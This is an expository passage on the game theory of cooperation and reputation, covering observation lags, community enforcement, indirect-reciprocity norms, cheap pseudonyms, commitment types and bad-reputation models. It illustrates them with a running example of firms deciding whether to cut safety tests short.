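Online ratings also show that delay can help even when the cheat is identified. A bad rating on eBay names the seller, yet *How Often Should Reputation Mechanisms Update a Trader's Reputation Profile?* (Dellarocas, 2006) found that a site can get more cooperation from sellers by updating a profile only after every k transactions, with a summary of the latest k ratings, if ratings are noisy and honest sellers' profit margins are high enough. Identification probably doesn't make delay pointless here because a seller can't compensate a buyer through future dealings if the buyer will never return, so punishment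 destroys value instead of transferring it. Waiting is useful only up to a point here too, because longer gaps between updates give a dishonest seller more chances to cheat buyers before each one (R. H. Smith School of Business, *Research by Chrysanthos Dellarocas*). The best k balances these losses against the damage that mistaken ratings do to honest sellers.

### Waiting until everyone has the news

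So far, both firms have received the news on the same day. If it reaches them at different times, a firm that learns of a cut test must guess whether the other firm knows it has found out. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) gives the example of two friends who live far apart and send each other gifts by post. Neither knows when the other receives a parcel, but the postmark shows which round it belongs to.

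If every signal arrives within L rounds, players can deal with the delay by splitting the game into L + 1 interleaved games and playing each one independently. With L = 3, rounds 0, 4, 8 and so on form the first of four games, and rounds 1, 5, 9 and so on form the second. By round 4, everyone has the signals from round 0, so nobody has to guess what the others have seen. Each interleaved game is the original game without a lag, played with a discount factor of δ^(L+1) instead of δ.

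For the testing game with certain news, this gives δ^4 ≥ 1/3, the same threshold of 0.76 as before. The method also works with noisy signals. Firms that needed a δ of 0.54 when p = 0.5 and q = 0.05 need one of 0.86 if the signals may take up to three extra rounds to arrive. More generally, Fudenberg and colleagues show that if players can sustain certain payoffs at every sufficiently high δ without a lag, sufficiently patient players can also attain them with a bounded lag, so the folk theorem still holds.

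It is harder to prove that cooperation can be sustained when there is no upper limit on the lag or when some signals never arrive. Splitting the repeated game into interleaved games and spacing the rounds of each further apart makes late signals rare, but a player can still reach the next round without having seen what happened in the last one. If one player will probably never learn what the other did, the other has no reason to cooperate.

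Fudenberg and colleagues consider two cases. With two players and almost perfect signals, the folk theorem holds if each signal has a small enough chance of never arriving. With more players, they assume that the underlying signal is public and identifies who deviated, and that everyone can send messages immediately. Each player reports the signal or says they have not seen it. If two reports conflict, or if nobody has seen the signal, cooperation ends for good.

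This rule makes lying risky, but it may also give a player who has seen nothing a reason to invent a signal, to prevent the breakdown that follows when everyone reports nothing. The theorem therefore requires that a player without a signal think it very likely that somebody else has one, so that an invented report would probably contradict a true one. Fudenberg and colleagues leave open whether the result holds if the messages themselves can take arbitrarily long to arrive.

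### A date the defector cannot move

In these models, chance or a fixed rule determines when a signal arrives. Fudenberg and colleagues study lags whose distribution is the same whatever the players do, so evidence of a cut test takes no longer to arrive than evidence of a full one. Delay has a very different effect when the defector can control it.

Suppose firm A holds the only copy of its test records and decides when to release them. After cutting a test, it gains by choosing a larger L. If it can postpone the release forever, it earns 1.5 in every round instead of 1, and no value of δ deters it. If hiding the records costs k per round, A still does better by cheating whenever k is less than g, so deterrence depends on the cost of concealment, and making A more patient does not help. An AI company that alone decides when to disclose how long its safety tests ran has this kind of control.

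Honest firms gain from pooling only because a cheat can neither choose the reporting date nor read the signals before it. In the trade association example, a firm escaped punishment if a single signal in the block was good. If firm A could see the signals arrive and decide when the block closed, it would keep the block open until a good one appeared, and so escape punishment. Even if A cut every test, each signal would be good with probability one half, so the chance of seven bad ones in a row is below 1%.

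A deadline can fix the length of a delay that the defector would otherwise control. Suppose the firms agree that records are due L rounds after each test, and treat a missing record as proof of a cut. Withholding the record then gains A nothing beyond the L + 1 rounds it would have had anyway, so the condition is again δ^(L+1) ≥ g/(1 + g). An honest firm may sometimes miss the deadline too, so this rule can cause false alarms, but everyone can see which firm is late.

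Even with a deadline, the firm that files a record still decides what goes in it. The vitamin manufacturers had this problem with each other's sales reports, so they checked the reports against customs data, which none of them could withhold or alter.

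## Reputation as a record that strangers can consult

The firms in the examples so far meet the same rivals in every round. When partners rarely meet twice, third parties have to punish defectors, and they can only respond to information that reaches them. In some models this is enough to sustain cooperation even when nobody keeps a record.

### Cooperation without records

Suppose a thousand firms play the testing game and are paired at random each round. A firm sees what its current partner does, but doesn't know who the partner is and learns nothing about other matches. Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* gives an example of a community that cooperates under these conditions.

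The firms use a strategy called contagion, which is grim trigger adapted to strangers. Each firm tests in full until a partner cuts a test, and from then on it cuts every test, whoever its partner is. If firm A cheats, its partner begins to cut tests in the next round, and the number of firms cutting tests roughly doubles each round. After ten rounds about 640 of the thousand firms are cutting tests, and after thirteen nearly all are, so A has almost no one left to exploit.

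Because of the doubling, the time this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of firms. A δ of about 0.89 is enough to deter cheating among a thousand firms, and about 0.95 among a million.

A patient firm whose partner has just cut a test may prefer to keep testing, because this slows the collapse. Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that softening the punishment can remove this problem. For example, the firms can return to cooperation whenever a public lottery produces a certain result. As Wolitzky explains, the lottery can make a firm that has seen only full tests just willing to keep testing. A firm that has seen a cut test knows that others are already cutting, which makes testing less attractive, so it cuts tests too. The softened strategy also survives occasional mistakes if they are rare enough for the size of the community.

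Cooperation in a large anonymous population breaks down if each player has a small, independent chance of being someone who always defects. Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that, however small this chance and however patient the other players are, average payoffs are close to those of universal defection if the population is large enough.

To see why, suppose each of the thousand firms has a 1% chance of being a permanent cheat. The chance of exactly ten cheats is 12.6%, and the chance of exactly eleven is 11.4%. If a normal firm also decides to cheat for ever, a community with ten cheats behaves like one with eleven, which was almost as likely anyway. The firm's decision therefore has little effect on how often it meets partners who test, and it gains 0.5 in every round in which it would itself have tested. With 100,000 firms, exactly 1,001 cheats is only about 0.1% less likely than exactly 1,000.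 The effect is easy to see under contagion, where ten cheats would start a collapse in the first round whatever the other firms did.

Recognizing one's partners is of limited help when there are many of them. Each pair of firms could play its own grim trigger, but two particular firms out of a thousand meet only about once in a thousand rounds, so they would need a δ of 0.998. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that when pairs meet too rarely for this to work, a small share of permanent cheats again leads nearly everyone to defect. A firm learns what only one partner did in each round, so keeping track of a thousand firms takes on the order of a thousand rounds, and a punishment that distant does not deter cheating.

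Gossip can supply the missing information. If partners tell each other before they play what they have heard about every other firm, one conversation can convey news of the whole community. Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that cooperation is then possible again under permissive conditions, and that the patience required depends on the logarithm of the community's size, as it did under contagion. News of cheating spreads about as fast as contagion did, but it now identifies the cheat, so the other firms can refuse to cooperate with that firm and go on cooperating with one another.

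The listeners must also understand what they hear. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, the study of gossip among AI agents, replaced open-ended messages with a 1 or 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no shared convention for what the digits meant. Even with a shared convention, several models did worse than with open-ended gossip.

### What counts as a bad record

Biologists who study this kind of cooperation call it *indirect reciprocity*. Their standard model is the helping game described earlier. In each round, a randomly chosen donor can give up c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. The testing game amounts to two such gifts at once, with c = 0.5 and b = 1.5.

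Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed the simplest record in 1998. Under *image scoring*, a donor's score rises after helping and falls after refusing, and donors help only recipients with good scores. Suppose that donors know a recipient's score with probability r and help when they don't know it. Someone who always helps gets b − c on average for each pair of turns as donor and recipient. Someone who never helps gets b whenever the donor is ignorant, which comes to (1 − r)b. Helping pays better when

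**r > c/b.**

In the example, firms must know a partner's record at least one third of the time.

This comparison assumes that donors will refuse people with bad scores. Under image scoring they have no good reason to, because refusing anyone lowers the donor's own score. In an example with four people who all start with good records, Ben refuses to help Ann, Cara then meets Ben, and finally Dov meets Cara. The table shows what happens if Cara and Dov help only people with good records.

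| Encounter | Image scoring | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Ben refuses Ann | Ben's record turns bad | Ben's record turns bad |
| Cara refuses Ben | Cara's record turns bad | Cara's record stays good |
| Dov meets Cara | Dov refuses her, and his record turns bad | Dov helps her, and his record stays good |

Under image scoring, three of the four now have bad records, although only Ben did anything wrong. Cara could have protected her score by helping Ben, but then Ben would have gone unpunished. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reviews theoretical work showing that image scoring cannot stabilize cooperation once people make mistakes, such as failing to help when they meant to.

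Standing rules fix this by considering the recipient's record. A refusal damages the donor's record only if the recipient was in good standing, so Cara's refusal is what *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls justified punishment. Rules can also differ in how they treat someone who helps a person with a bad record. The table below gives the donor's new record under four well-known rules.

| Rule | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
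|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically through rules of this kind, including those that also consider the donor's own previous record. A complete norm specifies how to judge donors and when to help, and there are 4,096 possible norms if every record is either good or bad. Eight of them, the *leading eight*, produce nearly full cooperation and resist every alternative way of behaving if everyone agrees on everyone's record. Simple standing and stern judging are among them. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) lists what the eight have in common. Good people help each other and keep their good records by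 doing so. People get a bad record for refusing to help someone good but not for refusing someone bad, and those with bad records can recover by helping someone good.

Glynatsi and colleagues also calculate what a good record is worth. Under simple standing or stern judging it is worth exactly b, because the record lasts until its owner's next turn as donor, and on average one turn as recipient comes before that. Helping a good person is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good record by more than c/b. For stern judging this gives

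**b/c > 1/((1 − ε)(1 − m)(1 − 2μ)),**

where ε is the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help, m is the chance that someone who means to help fails to, and μ is the chance of entering the wrong record. If hidden refusals are the only problem, observers must detect more than a fraction c/b of them, the same one third as under image scoring. If 10% of entries are also wrong, they must detect 42%.

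*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) studies a model in which people can refuse to help one another or give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. It finds that rules analogous to stern judging still do best when errors occur.

### When a list of past actions is enough

Standing rules need a lot of information. To know whether Cara was right to refuse Ben, an observer must know whether Ben was in bad standing, which depends on whether Ann was in good standing, and so on back through everyone's past partners. Economists have therefore asked how well a list of only a player's own past actions can support cooperation. The answer depends on ℓ, the loss a player suffers by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. In the testing game, ℓ is 0.5, the same as the temptation g.

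Let W be the future gain from having an act of cooperation on one's record. If the record shows only a player's own actions, W is the same whoever the partner is. Cooperating with someone who will cooperate means giving up g now, so a player will do it only if W is at least g. A player will defect against someone who will defect only if W is at most ℓ. Both conditions can hold only if g ≤ ℓ. When g = ℓ, as in the testing game, W must equal both, so players are indifferent about every choice, which is also the weakness of image scoring.

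Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, prove a version of this for an infinite population in which each player sees a small random sample of a partner's past actions and a few players are committed to fixed strategies. If g > ℓ, the only equilibrium robust to the presence of these committed players is for all normal players to defect every time. A partner who has often defected is likely to defect again, and defecting against a defector is less profitable than defecting against a cooperator. Players would therefore have more reason to defect against partners with good records than against those with bad ones.

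If g < ℓ, cooperation can last. When players see at least two of a partner's past actions, essentially only one pattern of behavior supports it. They cooperate if the sample shows no defections, sometimes defect if it shows one, and defect if it shows two or more. When players see only one past action, cooperation can last only if g is also no more than 1.

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, study records that merely count a player's defections. An act of cooperation sometimes goes down as a defection by mistake, and old players gradually leave as new ones arrive. Two players cooperate if both have fewer than K recorded defections, and otherwise both defect. If K is too small, mistakes soon leave almost everyone with a bad record. If it is too large, players with clean records can defect freely for a while. With long lives and rare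 mistakes, a suitable K supports cooperation if

**g < ℓ/(1 + ℓ).**

The largest share of players who can then have good records is also ℓ/(1 + ℓ). This limit comes from players who are one defection away from K. If s is the share of players with good records, one of these players can expect s/(1 − s) more rounds of mutual cooperation, worth 1 each, before meeting someone with a bad record. The player is then supposed to defect, and so lose the good record. If the record were worth more than ℓ, the player would cooperate instead to keep it. So s/(1 − s) can be at most ℓ, which means s can be at most ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

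The testing game fails this condition, since 0.5 is more than 0.5/1.5. If a firm that tested alone lost 2.5 instead of 0.5, up to 71% of firms could have good records. Clark and colleagues give animals that mob a predator as a natural case of a large ℓ, because an animal that confronts a predator alone is in much more danger.

### What is gained by recording the partner's behavior

If the record also shows how the partner behaved, observers can tell a firm that cut its test against an honest partner from one that was responding to a cheat. Heller and Mohlin compare four kinds of information, each drawn from a sample of at least two past matches.

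| What players see of a partner's past matches | When full cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| The partner's own actions | g < ℓ |
| Only whether both sides cooperated | g < (1 + ℓ)/2 |
| Both sides' actions | g < (1 + ℓ)/2 |
| The partner's actions against cooperators only | in every prisoner's dilemma |

For the testing game, any of the last three would be enough. But more information does not always help. With g = 2.5 and ℓ = 3, players could cooperate if they saw only each other's past actions, but not if they also saw what each other's past partners had done.

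The limit of (1 + ℓ)/2 is easiest to explain when players see only whether anyone defected in a match, but not who. A defector gains g now, and loses 1 + ℓ each time a future partner defects in response while the defector cooperates. If g is more than half of 1 + ℓ, defection is unprofitable only if each defection provokes more than half a defection on average against the defector. But future partners can't tell the defector from the victim, so the victim provokes just as many. Each defection then leads to more than one further defection, and cooperation breaks down.

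The record in the last row of the table avoids these problems by leaving out anything a player did to a defector. A firm can then punish a cheat without marking its own record, so it has no reason to spare one. Wolitzky describes a similar general result. In a very large population of patient strangers, a record that depends on both sides' actions in each match can support cooperation whatever the values of g and ℓ. The record can be a simple summary, and nobody has to trace the standing of past partners' partners.

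Another remedy is to let either player call off a match, which gives both a payoff between 0 and 1. Honest players can then punish a cheat by leaving. Leaving looks different from cheating, so strangers need only a record of a player's own actions. A buyer does much the same by declining to deal with a badly rated seller.

A record can also contain too much detail. Wolitzky recounts a model by Bhaskar and Thomas in which lenders see exactly what a borrower did in each of the last T periods. If the borrower's only default was T periods ago, it is about to drop off the record, so the borrower has as much reason to repay as a borrower with a clean record. Lenders therefore ignore that default. The record then effectively covers T − 1 periods, and the same argument repeats until lenders ignore the whole record. Lending revives if lenders learn only whether the borrower defaulted at some point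 in the last T periods.

### When observers disagree

The leading eight strategies work when everyone agrees on who is good. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes this agreement as coming from a central authority that observes everyone's behavior and assigns reputations. If people keep private records instead, one misperception can spread.

Eve now joins the four people from before. She wrongly believes that Cara is bad, and everyone follows stern judging. When Dov helps Cara, the others think well of him, but Eve marks him down for helping someone she thinks is bad. Eve later refuses to help Dov, and the others mark her down for refusing a good person. Her mistake about Cara has damaged both Dov's record and her own, even though everyone followed the norm.

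Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated this process for each of the leading eight norms. Each observer independently saw 90% of interactions and misperceived 5% of those. Under stern judging, people's opinions of one another ended up random. Under judging, a related and stricter norm, everyone came to regard everyone else as bad. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) also describes both as strict norms that fail to sustain cooperation once people disagree.

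Hilbe and colleagues then let people choose among following the norm, always helping and never helping by imitating whoever was earning more. With b/c = 5, four of the eight norms, including simple standing and stern judging, were in use less than 1% of the time. Only consistent standing did well against both alternatives, and even under that norm cooperation rarely exceeded 65%. Under simple standing and some of the other norms, people who never helped could also earn good records by refusing to help one another, which made them hard to displace once they were common.

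Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, prove that if people's opinions are statistically independent, no norm that makes help conditional on records can be strictly stable. Suppose Cara thinks Ben is bad and is deciding whether to help him while Dov watches. How her choice affects her future depends on Dov's opinion of Ben, which she cannot infer from her own. She should therefore help everyone or nobody, depending on the payoffs.

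Even a little disagreement can matter, because it is concentrated on people whom someone considers bad. Suppose that everyone watches every interaction, follows simple standing and makes rare, independent errors. In Murase and Hilbe's model, when Cara thinks Ben is bad, another observer thinks he is good about half the time. If Cara refuses to cooperate with Ben, she saves c but has a one-half chance of losing her good record with that observer, which is worth b. Refusing benefits her only if b/c is below 2. In the testing game b/c is 3, so firms would do better to cooperate even with partners they believed were cheats, and cheating would go unpunished.

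Gossip reduces disagreement by letting people copy one another's opinions. With a 2% error rate and the payoffs of the testing game, Murase and Hilbe's equations imply that stern judging becomes stable once gossip removes about 18% of the disagreement that would arise if people formed opinions independently. The cooperation rate is then only about 60%, but it reaches 94% if gossip removes 63% of the disagreement.

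A single public record removes disagreement about reputations. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024) studies a body that judges everyone by stern judging and announces the results. If a single judge errs with probability u, people cooperate in a fraction 1 − u of interactions, and cooperation is stable when b/c exceeds 1/(1 − 2u). A judge who is wrong 10% of the time therefore supports 90% cooperation, provided b/c is above 1.25. Private observers following the same norm cannot support any cooperation, even if each is wrong only 2% of the time. The public judge's mistakes harm the people misjudged but do not cause further disputes, because everyone acts on the same mistake. These results assume that the judge does not take bribes.

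Reputation can also sustain cooperation when opinions are private. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, found that graded scores can stabilize cooperation where labels of good and bad fail. Krellner and Han (2025), in *Words are not Wind*, keep the two labels but have observers judge only what people do after promising each other to cooperate. Two people may make this joint promise publicly before playing the prisoner's dilemma. Each agrees only if they trust the other, and without a joint promise they both defect.

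Because observers judge only whether people keep their promises, a person who distrusts a partner can decline to promise and then defect without damaging their record. Observers don't need an opinion of the partner to judge the person, so disagreement about the partner doesn't lead to disagreement about the person. If each observer misperceives 5% of actions, people who keep their promises have a good record with about 95% of observers, and people who break them have one with about 5%. Observers don't have to share their opinions, but everyone must know which promises were made.

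### New names

A record deters cheating only if cheaters can't discard it. On many online platforms, a seller with bad ratings can close the account and open another under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analyzed these "cheap pseudonyms" in 2001. As Wolitzky explains, a cheater who can start over is never worse off than a newcomer, so the community can't punish cheaters more severely than it treats newcomers.

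In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers pay dues by always cooperating while established members sometimes defect against them. In the testing game, a newcomer that tests in full while its partner cuts gets −0.5 instead of 1, a loss of 1.5. If established firms cut against a newcomer with probability x in its first round, a firm that cheats and returns under a new name gains 0.5 now and loses 1.5x on average in the next round. With δ = 0.9, x must be at least 0.37 to deter this. These defections must not count against the established firms' records.

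Honest newcomers bear the same average loss of about 0.56, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick showed that if players sometimes make mistakes, easily replaced pseudonyms limit what the community can achieve, however patient its members are, and that simple dues come close to that limit. An entry fee of 0.56 would deter the same cheats in this example, and whoever collected the fee would gain what the newcomer lost. When an established firm cuts its test instead, it gains only 0.5 of the 1.5 that the newcomer loses.

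## Reputation as a belief about what kind of player someone is

In most of the models so far, everyone knows what the players want, and a bad record matters because others follow a rule for responding to it. A record can also be evidence of what kind of player someone is. If some firms would test in full whatever the cost, a customer who sees a long run of full tests has reason to expect another. Game theorists also use "reputation" here to mean the probability that others assign to a player being a *commitment type*, one who follows a fixed strategy regardless of the payoffs. An ordinary player, who wants the highest payoff, may gain by imitating a commitment type.

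### Cooperation in a game with a known end

Two firms that know which release will be their last should never cooperate if they reason backward from that release, yet people in such games often do. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that a small doubt about what kind of player one of them is is enough to explain this cooperation.

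Suppose firm B thinks there is a 10% chance that firm A can only play tit-for-tat, testing in full in the first round and then copying B's previous move. Otherwise A is an ordinary firm. Neither firm discounts future payoffs.

In the last round, an ordinary A cuts its test. If A cuts a test in any earlier round after B has tested in full, B knows that A is ordinary. The backward argument then applies, and both firms cut every remaining test. An ordinary A that cheats therefore gets at most 1.5 from that point on.

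To see what A gets by continuing to imitate tit-for-tat, consider B's options with n rounds left. If B tested in the last round, it can go on testing until A cuts a test, and cut every test after that. This earns B a total of n if A plays tit-for-tat and costs it at most 0.5 if A is ordinary, so B can expect at least 0.1n − 0.5. If A copies B's moves, its total can never fall more than 2 below B's. Allowing for the worst case at each step, Kreps and colleagues' inequalities give an ordinary A at least

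0.1(n − 2) − 3.5

from testing now and imitating tit-for-tat afterwards. This is more than the 1.5 from cheating whenever n is above 52. Until then an ordinary A behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player, so B learns nothing about it and still puts the chance at 10%.

Setting aside equilibria that both firms could improve on, Kreps and colleagues conclude that nobody cheats while more than 53 rounds remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the firms cooperate for at least the first 947. If the chance of tit-for-tat is only 1%, the limit rises from 53 rounds to 503. Neither limit depends on the length of the game, and both are higher than they need to be. If B were certain that A played tit-for-tat, for example, B would cheat only in the last round, but the formula would allow for cheating in the last eight.

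Even when B knows that A is ordinary, A has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat if A isn't sure that B knows. B then gains by acting as if it were deceived.

The result depends on what kind of commitment B thinks A might have made. If B thought A might always test in full, whatever B did, B would cut every test, because a partner who never retaliates gives B no reason to cooperate. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, recounts Fudenberg and Maskin's more general finding that, with a suitable small doubt about each player, a long game of fixed length can have an equilibrium close to any feasible outcome that both players prefer to mutual defection. A theory that allows any kind of doubt therefore predicts very little.

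### What a patient firm can secure

Predictions are much more precise when one long-lived player faces a series of partners who each play once. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) studies this case, assuming that partners see all previous play. The result doesn't help explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a partner who plays only once will defect whatever it expects. It matters when only one side is tempted to cheat, as with a firm and its customers. In the following example, the firm has the same payoffs as in the testing game, and its payoff is listed first.

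| | Customer buys | Customer doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests in full** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0 |
| **Firm cuts the test short** | 1.5, −1 | 0, 0 |

A customer buys if the chance of a full test is more than one half. The firm wants to commit publicly to full tests, which would give it 1 in every round. This is its *Stackelberg payoff*, the most it could get by publicly committing to a single action. If everyone knows that the firm is ordinary, this outcome is possible when the firm is patient, but there is also an equilibrium in which nobody ever buys and the firm never tests.

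Now suppose customers initially believe there is a 10% chance that the firm always tests in full, and they can inspect every past test, including those for products that nobody bought. If the firm tests in full every time, at most three customers will refuse to buy. A customer refuses only if they think a full test is no more than 50% likely, so when the firm tests in full anyway, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that it always does. That probability can go from 10% to 20%, 40% and 80%, but a fourth doubling would take it above 100%.

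The firm can therefore guarantee itself an average payoff of at least 1.5δ³ − 0.5, which is 0.59 at δ = 0.9 and 0.96 at δ = 0.99. An equilibrium in which nobody ever buys is no longer possible for such a firm. If customers started with a belief of one in a million, at most 19 would refuse. In general, the number of refusals is at most log μ / log c, where μ is the initial belief and c is the confidence customers need before they buy.

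Customers only have to expect the firm to test, even if they think it is an ordinary firm imitating a committed one. The theorem also doesn't show that the firm always tests in equilibrium, since another strategy may be more profitable.

*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) stresses that the guarantee depends on the firm having many rounds ahead of it. A firm that expects to close after three rounds has no reason to use all of them to win trust.

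It also relies on customers who don't look ahead. A rival that will play for many rounds may suspect that firm A will test only until the rival starts to cooperate, and will then punish it. Wolitzky explains that full tests can't rule this out if the rival has never cooperated. Two equally patient firms therefore have no general guarantee of this kind. In one example, both players do best if they take the same action and each might be committed to it, yet some equilibria give them almost nothing.

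### How quickly observers learn

*Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1992) extended the result to noisy signals. If the signals statistically distinguish the long-lived player's strategies, a sufficiently patient player can still get nearly the payoff it would get by publicly committing to a strategy. The patience required depends on how fast observers learn.

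Suppose observers think there is a 10% chance that a firm always tests in full and a 90% chance that it always cuts corners. A full test produces a good signal with probability 0.95. If a cut test produces one with probability 0.10, a good signal is 9.5 times as likely from a firm that tests in full as from one that cuts corners. After one good signal, the odds that the firm tests in full rise from 1:9 to 9.5:9, which is a probability of about 51%.

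If a cut test produces a good signal with probability 0.90, each good signal multiplies the odds that the firm is honest by only 0.95/0.90, or 1.056. Observers then need 41 good signals in a row before they think the firm is more likely honest than not.

| | Good signal after 10% of cut tests | Good signal after 90% of cut tests |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after one good signal | 51% | 10.5% |
| Unbroken run needed to pass 50% | 1 | 41 |
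| Good signals needed to make up for a bad one | 2 | 13 |

Even an honest firm has only a 12% chance of starting with 41 good signals in a row. If one signal in twenty is bad, as usual, the belief takes about 130 tests to reach 50%. If the firm lost 0.5 in each of those rounds because nobody bought, and earned 1 in every round afterwards, its average payoff at δ = 0.99 would be about −0.09. It would do better by never testing. Fudenberg and Levine's theorem still applies to this signal, but only a far more patient firm would gain much from it. If good signals were equally likely after full and cut tests, the belief would stay at 10%.

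The more customers expect an ordinary firm to imitate an honest one by testing in full, the less a good signal raises their belief that the firm is committed. But customers who expect a full test are also willing to buy, so the theorem can be proved without working out exactly what an ordinary firm does.

### Why reputations wear away

A very good reputation weakens a firm's incentive to maintain it. After six good signals of the more informative kind, observers are 99.999% sure that the firm is honest. One bad signal lowers this to 99.98%, and it would take four in a row to bring it below 50%. An ordinary firm with such a record can therefore cut a test with almost no damage to its reputation.

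Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that in any equilibrium, customers' belief that an ordinary firm is committed converges to zero with probability one, so the firm eventually loses its reputation. They assume that every signal is possible after every action, that signals eventually distinguish the actions, and that the committed behavior would not be an equilibrium of a single round.

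The proof is by contradiction. Suppose customers remain permanently unsure whether the firm is committed to full testing. The signals from both kinds of firm must then look the same, or customers would eventually learn which kind they faced. So customers must expect an ordinary firm to test in full as well, and they buy regardless of the latest signal. But an ordinary firm would then cut its tests, which contradicts what customers expect.

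This result depends on customers' observations being noisy. If customers can see whether the firm runs every test, skipping one immediately reveals that the firm is ordinary and can end all future sales. That threat may lead the firm to keep testing, and so keep its reputation, forever.

This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's theorem, which concerns the firm's average payoff from the start. A firm with a δ of 0.99 gives 63% of its weight to the first hundred rounds and almost none to rounds after the thousandth, so it can earn close to its commitment payoff even if it has no reputation left by the thousandth round. Later customers bear the loss, so Cripps and colleagues suggest that customers may care about their place in the queue.

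A firm's reputation can last if something, such as a possible change of owners, keeps renewing doubt about what kind of firm it is. Wolitzky describes a result by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson for a firm whose type has a small fixed chance of changing in each round. The loss from starting with little reputation grows only with the logarithm of how rare such changes are, so even a small chance of new owners preserves much of the incentive.

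When firms relax may also depend on what customers hear. In a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, which Wolitzky (2024) describes in *Reputation in Markets*, a firm's investment gradually changes the quality of its product, and customers learn about quality only from occasional news. If the only news is of breakthroughs, the firm invests while its reputation is low and stops once it is high. If the only news is of breakdowns, a firm with a high reputation keeps investing to protect it, while one with a low reputation stops investing.

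### When the wish to look good does harm

In the cases so far, a firm improves its reputation by doing what its customers want. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) construct an example in which an honest expert can look good only by harming the customer.

A motorist decides whether to hire a mechanic. The car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. The motorist's payoff is 1 for the right repair, -2 for the wrong one, and 0 for not hiring. (The original model allows any loss larger than the gain.) An honest mechanic shares the motorist's payoffs and so wants to do the right repair. A bad mechanic replaces the engine every time. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic did but not whether they were right.

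Suppose motorists think there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad. An honest mechanic replaces half of all engines and a bad one replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. After eight replacements in a row, the probability is 72%. Motorists stop hiring the mechanic once the probability exceeds 67%, even if they expect an honest mechanic to do the right repair.

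An honest mechanic who has replaced seven engines in a row may find that the eighth car also needs a new engine. Replacing that engine would end the business. A tune-up would be the wrong repair, but it would prove that the mechanic isn't bad. If motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be honest, the mechanic gains by doing the tune-up whenever δ is above 0.75.

The eighth motorist can foresee that an honest mechanic will do a tune-up and a bad one will replace the engine, whatever the car needs, so the motorist expects to lose 0.5 and stays away. The seventh replacement then becomes the one that ends the business, so the seventh motorist stays away too. This reasoning extends back to the first motorist, so nobody ever hires the mechanic. The mechanic cannot fix this by working honestly, because without customers there is no work for motorists to see.

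Motorists may sometimes hire a mechanic in equilibrium if they don't always return to one they know to be honest. Wolitzky notes that the honest mechanic's average payoff still falls to zero as the discount factor δ approaches 1. Patience makes the problem worse because a more patient mechanic values clearing their name more.

In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) identify general conditions for this. It happens when customers can stay away, everything the expert could do to attract them sometimes produces a signal that looks bad, and the expert can make that signal less likely by doing something customers don't want. Telling later motorists whether each car ran well after the repair doesn't solve the problem if that information is sometimes wrong.

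Several changes to the game do avoid it:

- **Enough committed honest mechanics.** If more than a third of mechanics would always do the right repair whatever it did to their reputation, motorists would hire even if they expected the worst of the others. A few such mechanics don't help much. When committed honest mechanics and bad ones are both rare, the honest ones must outnumber the bad ones by a ratio that grows without limit as both become rarer.
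- **A visible gift.** A mechanic who can publicly give the customer more than 0.5 makes it worth hiring someone who only does tune-ups. If bad mechanics never give anything, one gift proves that the mechanic isn't bad.
- **Full observation.** The problem cannot take this form if later customers see exactly what the expert did whenever someone hired them. In the mechanic's case this would have to include how the repair depended on the car's condition.
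- **Customers with a future.** Ely and Välimäki show that the loss can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. The owner of a fleet of cars, for instance, may accept some risk on one repair to learn whom to trust with the rest.

*Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, published in *Economic Inquiry*, studies a version of the mechanic game in which motorists see only recent rounds. If their memory is long, bad signals keep motorists away, and the resulting lack of business keeps later motorists away too. A short memory removes the bad reputation, but only because motorists never learn enough to change their decisions. No intermediate length of this kind of memory gives them useful information without also tempting the mechanic to do the wrong repair.

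### Ratings that leave things out

Hiding part of the record can help when reputations wear away because customers become too sure. Ekmekci (2011), in *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, studies a seller whose buyers can't see past signals. A central body, such as an auction site, sees all the signals and publishes a rating in every round. If there is some chance that the seller is committed to good conduct, a system with a limited number of possible ratings can keep the seller's expected payoff close to the commitment payoff after every history.

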